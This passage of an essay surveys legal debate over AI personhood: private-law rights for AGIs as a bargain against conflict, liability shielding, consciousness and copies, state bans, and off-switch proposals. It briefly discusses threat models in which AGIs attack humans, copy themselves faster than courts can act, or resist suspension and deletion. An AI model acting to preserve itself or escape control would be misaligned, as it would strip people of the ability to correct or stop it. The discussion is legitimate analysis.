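They would instead let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Contracts can benefit both sides. People might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a disease. Nobody could enforce a peace treaty between humans and AGIs, because after a serious breach there might be no one left to sue. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, and billions of them would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

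Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both hold back, making it 5. If the humans hold back, the AGI now does better by holding back too, since 5 is more than 4. But if it expects them to attack, it still does better by attacking. On these figures, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side must also trust the other to hold back. The gains from trade must also keep up with the gains from violence. If the AGI could get 10 by attacking, trade would have to add more than 7. Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights are "not a panacea" and discuss several ways conflict could still break out.

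Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to others. Suppose an hour of an AGI's time is worth £1,000 in drug research, and a bookkeeping job would take the AGI one hour and a person five. The AGI gains by paying the person anything less than £1,000 for the job. But if it could run another copy of itself for £10 an hour, it would pay the person no more than £10. The argument therefore depends on computing power staying scarce and expensive.

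AI systems with these rights would no longer be tools in law, since an AGI that owned property would be a legal person. Salib and Goldstein think AGIs need private-law rights before legal duties can work, because a fine deters only someone with something to lose. This is a serious problem for proposals to give AI agents duties without rights. However, the argument has little force for the purchasing agent, because the manufacturer can switch it off and nobody has to bargain with it.

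### Marriages, legacies and a law that makes sense

Alexander and colleagues reject company-style personhood as a long-term answer. They tentatively conclude that some future AI systems should be natural persons, because otherwise the law as a whole will stop making sense. They would still treat today's systems as legal objects. If a company copies, retrains or merges its models, nobody can say which resulting model is the person, or whether it is still the same person.

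The paper's examples come mostly from family life. Suppose a country lets people marry companion robots but still classes the robots as objects. The robot could not legally consent to the marriage, pay tax, or sign an adopted child up for a school activity when the human parent was away. A neighbouring country might refuse to recognise the marriage at all. The paper also gives a historical example of a contradictory status. Many Canadian women could vote in federal elections from 1918, but they could not sit in the Senate until 1929, when judges in London ruled that women were "persons" under the constitution.

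Existing law can deal with some of these cases. People already provide for their pets by leaving money to a trustee, who spends it on the animal. A trustee could pay for a robot's repairs in the same way, although Alexander and colleagues find it hard to imagine how someone could leave money to a robot that remained an object. Legislatures can also refuse to recognise marriages to robots, as they refuse to recognise other marriages. As the paper points out, animal welfare laws protect animals without making them persons.

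Unlike a dog, a robot might ask to manage its own money, but a court would have to take that request seriously only if the robot's wishes mattered. The paper tries to argue from the coherence of the law without taking a position on the moral status of AI, but the hardest cases seem to require one.

### Hiding behind an AI person

*Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) makes the best-known case against AI personhood. It examines earlier legal fictions of personhood that led to abuse or incoherence, and concludes that the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighs the "highly precarious moral interests" that personhood might protect. Bryson still holds this view in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026).

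In Chesterman's example, if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which owns nothing. Creditors of the International Tin Council faced a similar problem. The Council, which 22 countries and the European Community had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the creditors could not sue the member states, because the Council was a separate legal person. The members later paid part of the debt in a settlement.

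*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) also argues that robot rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights. On this view, such rights could mainly protect the companies that make and use AI from legal accountability.

Companies already describe their software differently depending on what they need to prove. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) collects examples from American lawsuits. Elon Musk's company xAI told a court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot, Grok, was an expressive act and that Grok's outputs were protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's own name. Character.AI argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive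 its chatbot's words, and also that the chatbot was a service to which product liability did not apply. The judge accepted neither argument at that stage. Both companies made these arguments while their chatbots were legally things, so refusing personhood doesn't stop companies from evading responsibility, though it does remove one possible excuse.

Alexander and colleagues reply that personhood need not release anyone from liability. Employers are liable for their employees even though employees are legal persons, and a legislature could make developers liable for AI persons or require developers to insure them. This is legally correct, but it weakens the practical argument for personhood. If the developer remains fully liable, the victim gains little from also being able to sue the AI agent, unless the agent has its own money. If the developer's liability is limited, the victim may be worse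 off.

### Consciousness, copies and control

Hoel and Aguirre oppose both kinds of personhood. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. They argue that natural personhood requires a particular kind of consciousness, in which unified experiences, some good and some bad, last over time and belong to one continuing self.

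Hoel and Aguirre think the architecture of current neural networks makes any consciousness unlikely. They also think that if such networks were conscious, it wouldn't be the right sort of consciousness for legal rights, because today's leading systems often work as swarms of copies. If a thousand copies of an agent share a job for an hour and then stop, it is hard to identify one lasting individual who could hold the rights. This objection is stronger than the argument from architecture, which depends on unsettled science, but it might not apply to a single robot that kept its own memories for twenty years.

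Their second argument is that AI rights would lead to a loss of human control. Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that the purpose of rights is freedom from control. AI systems could also copy themselves, so if they had the right to vote, they would quickly outnumber human voters. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election, and 160 million copies of one AI agent could outvote them all.

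Nobody discussed here proposes giving AI systems the right to vote, but Hoel and Aguirre worry that smaller rights would lead to larger ones, because AI systems can argue for themselves and people readily see them as human. They think the most likely first step is companies run by AI, since an AI agent in charge of a company could use the rights companies already have, including the right to spend money to influence elections.

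The history of companies partly supports those who favor limited legal personhood for AI agents. American companies began with limited powers, and the Supreme Court has since given them wide freedom to spend money on political speech and, in some cases, religious exemptions from federal law. But after centuries as legal persons, companies still can't vote. Supporters of limited personhood can fairly say that a right to make contracts need not lead to a right to vote, although they can't promise that later legislatures and courts will stop where they would.

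Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer the argument about control by distinguishing an off-switch, which suspends a system while saving its data, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. Governments already restrict people's freedom to protect the public, through quarantine, pretrial detention and compulsory psychiatric treatment. Alexander and Simon think American law could justify a mandatory off-switch on similar grounds, with regular safety reviews, even for AI systems with a fundamental right to go on existing. Deletion would be much harder to justify. Company-style legal persons don't raise this problem, because the state can already dissolve a company.

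A dangerous system might be able to copy itself in minutes, long before a court could hold a hearing. The law can let officials suspend the system first and have a court review the decision afterwards, as it does when health officials isolate an infectious patient. Indefinite suspension is a harder case. Most patients recover and most defendants eventually get a trial, but a system that never passed its safety review might stay switched off for ever, which in practice would be close to deletion.

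Alexander and Simon also suggest that an AI system with secure rights might accept suspension more willingly than one that expected deletion. Salib and Goldstein are sceptical of promises like this. Alexander and Simon would legally bar governments from withdrawing the right, but governments have often broken such promises to humans, and an intelligent system would know that.

Hoel and Aguirre propose to require human control over AI systems, register the systems and ensure that courts can read the systems' reasons for decisions. They also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" designs, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying the systems rights would not wrong them. The aim is sensible, and Alexander and Simon don't argue for building systems that would qualify as persons either. But developers can follow this rule only if scientists know which features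 produce consciousness, and scientists do not agree on that.

These arguments don't give lawmakers a good reason to make today's AI agents legal persons. Company-style personhood would help victims only if the agent had money, and a law could require a fund or insurance without making the agent a person. The arguments for cooperation and natural personhood concern systems that could resist us or that had lasting experiences of their own. If such systems existed, calling them tools would not settle what people owed them.

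### States that have said no

Idaho passed the first American ban in 2022, denying personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota added similar exclusions to its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and many other things, including land, bodies of water and plants. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with bans by November 2026 and call the situation "unstable".

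The Idaho and Utah laws are weak evidence that AI was already straining the courts. Their lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rivers and animals as about AI, and campaigners had been seeking legal rights for Utah's Great Salt Lake. In both states, the question of who counts as a person also bears on abortion. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's definition of murder covers the killing of an embryo, and that a bill there would make embryos full persons from conception.

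Later bills deal with AI more specifically. As introduced in September 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. It would generally make the owner or user responsible for harm an AI system caused, while allowing claims against developers for defects. Missouri legislators proposed a similar bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

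The Law Commission of England and Wales has been more open to the idea. In its 2025 discussion paper, the Commission raised separate legal personality for some AI systems as a possible, though radical, way to fill liability gaps. It did not recommend the change and doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify it. It also recognised that developers might use AI persons to shield themselves from liability.

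### What a ban protects

The bans, the Ohio bill and California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, protect different parts of strict tool status:

| Law or bill | Agent is not a person | Someone is always responsible | Agent's choices never matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho and Utah bans | Protected | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Ohio bill, as introduced | Protected | Largely protected, by naming the owner or user | Partly protected |
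| California's AB 316 | Not addressed | Partly protected, but a defendant can still escape liability | Partly protected |

If the purchasing agent had deleted the supplier's records in Utah, the ban would prevent the manufacturer from arguing that the agent was a legal person who should pay instead. The supplier would still have to prove that someone had been careless. Under the Ohio bill, the supplier could argue that the manufacturer was responsible simply because it had used the agent, but a court would have to decide whether the bill removed the need to prove fault.

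A ban on personhood also wouldn't stop an AI agent from running a company, because the company would be the legal person. If Delaware allowed such companies, they could probably do business in Utah like other out-of-state companies. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from managing companies, but American courts usually let the state where a company was formed decide who may manage it. An Ohio supplier might therefore deal with a Delaware company run by an AI system that the bill would bar from managing an Ohio company.

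The bans show that AI personhood has little political support in these states, but a later legislature could repeal them by an ordinary vote. They also remove one possible response to unpaid claims without providing another. If victims often went uncompensated, legislators would still have to choose among insurance, compulsory funds and stricter liability for companies.
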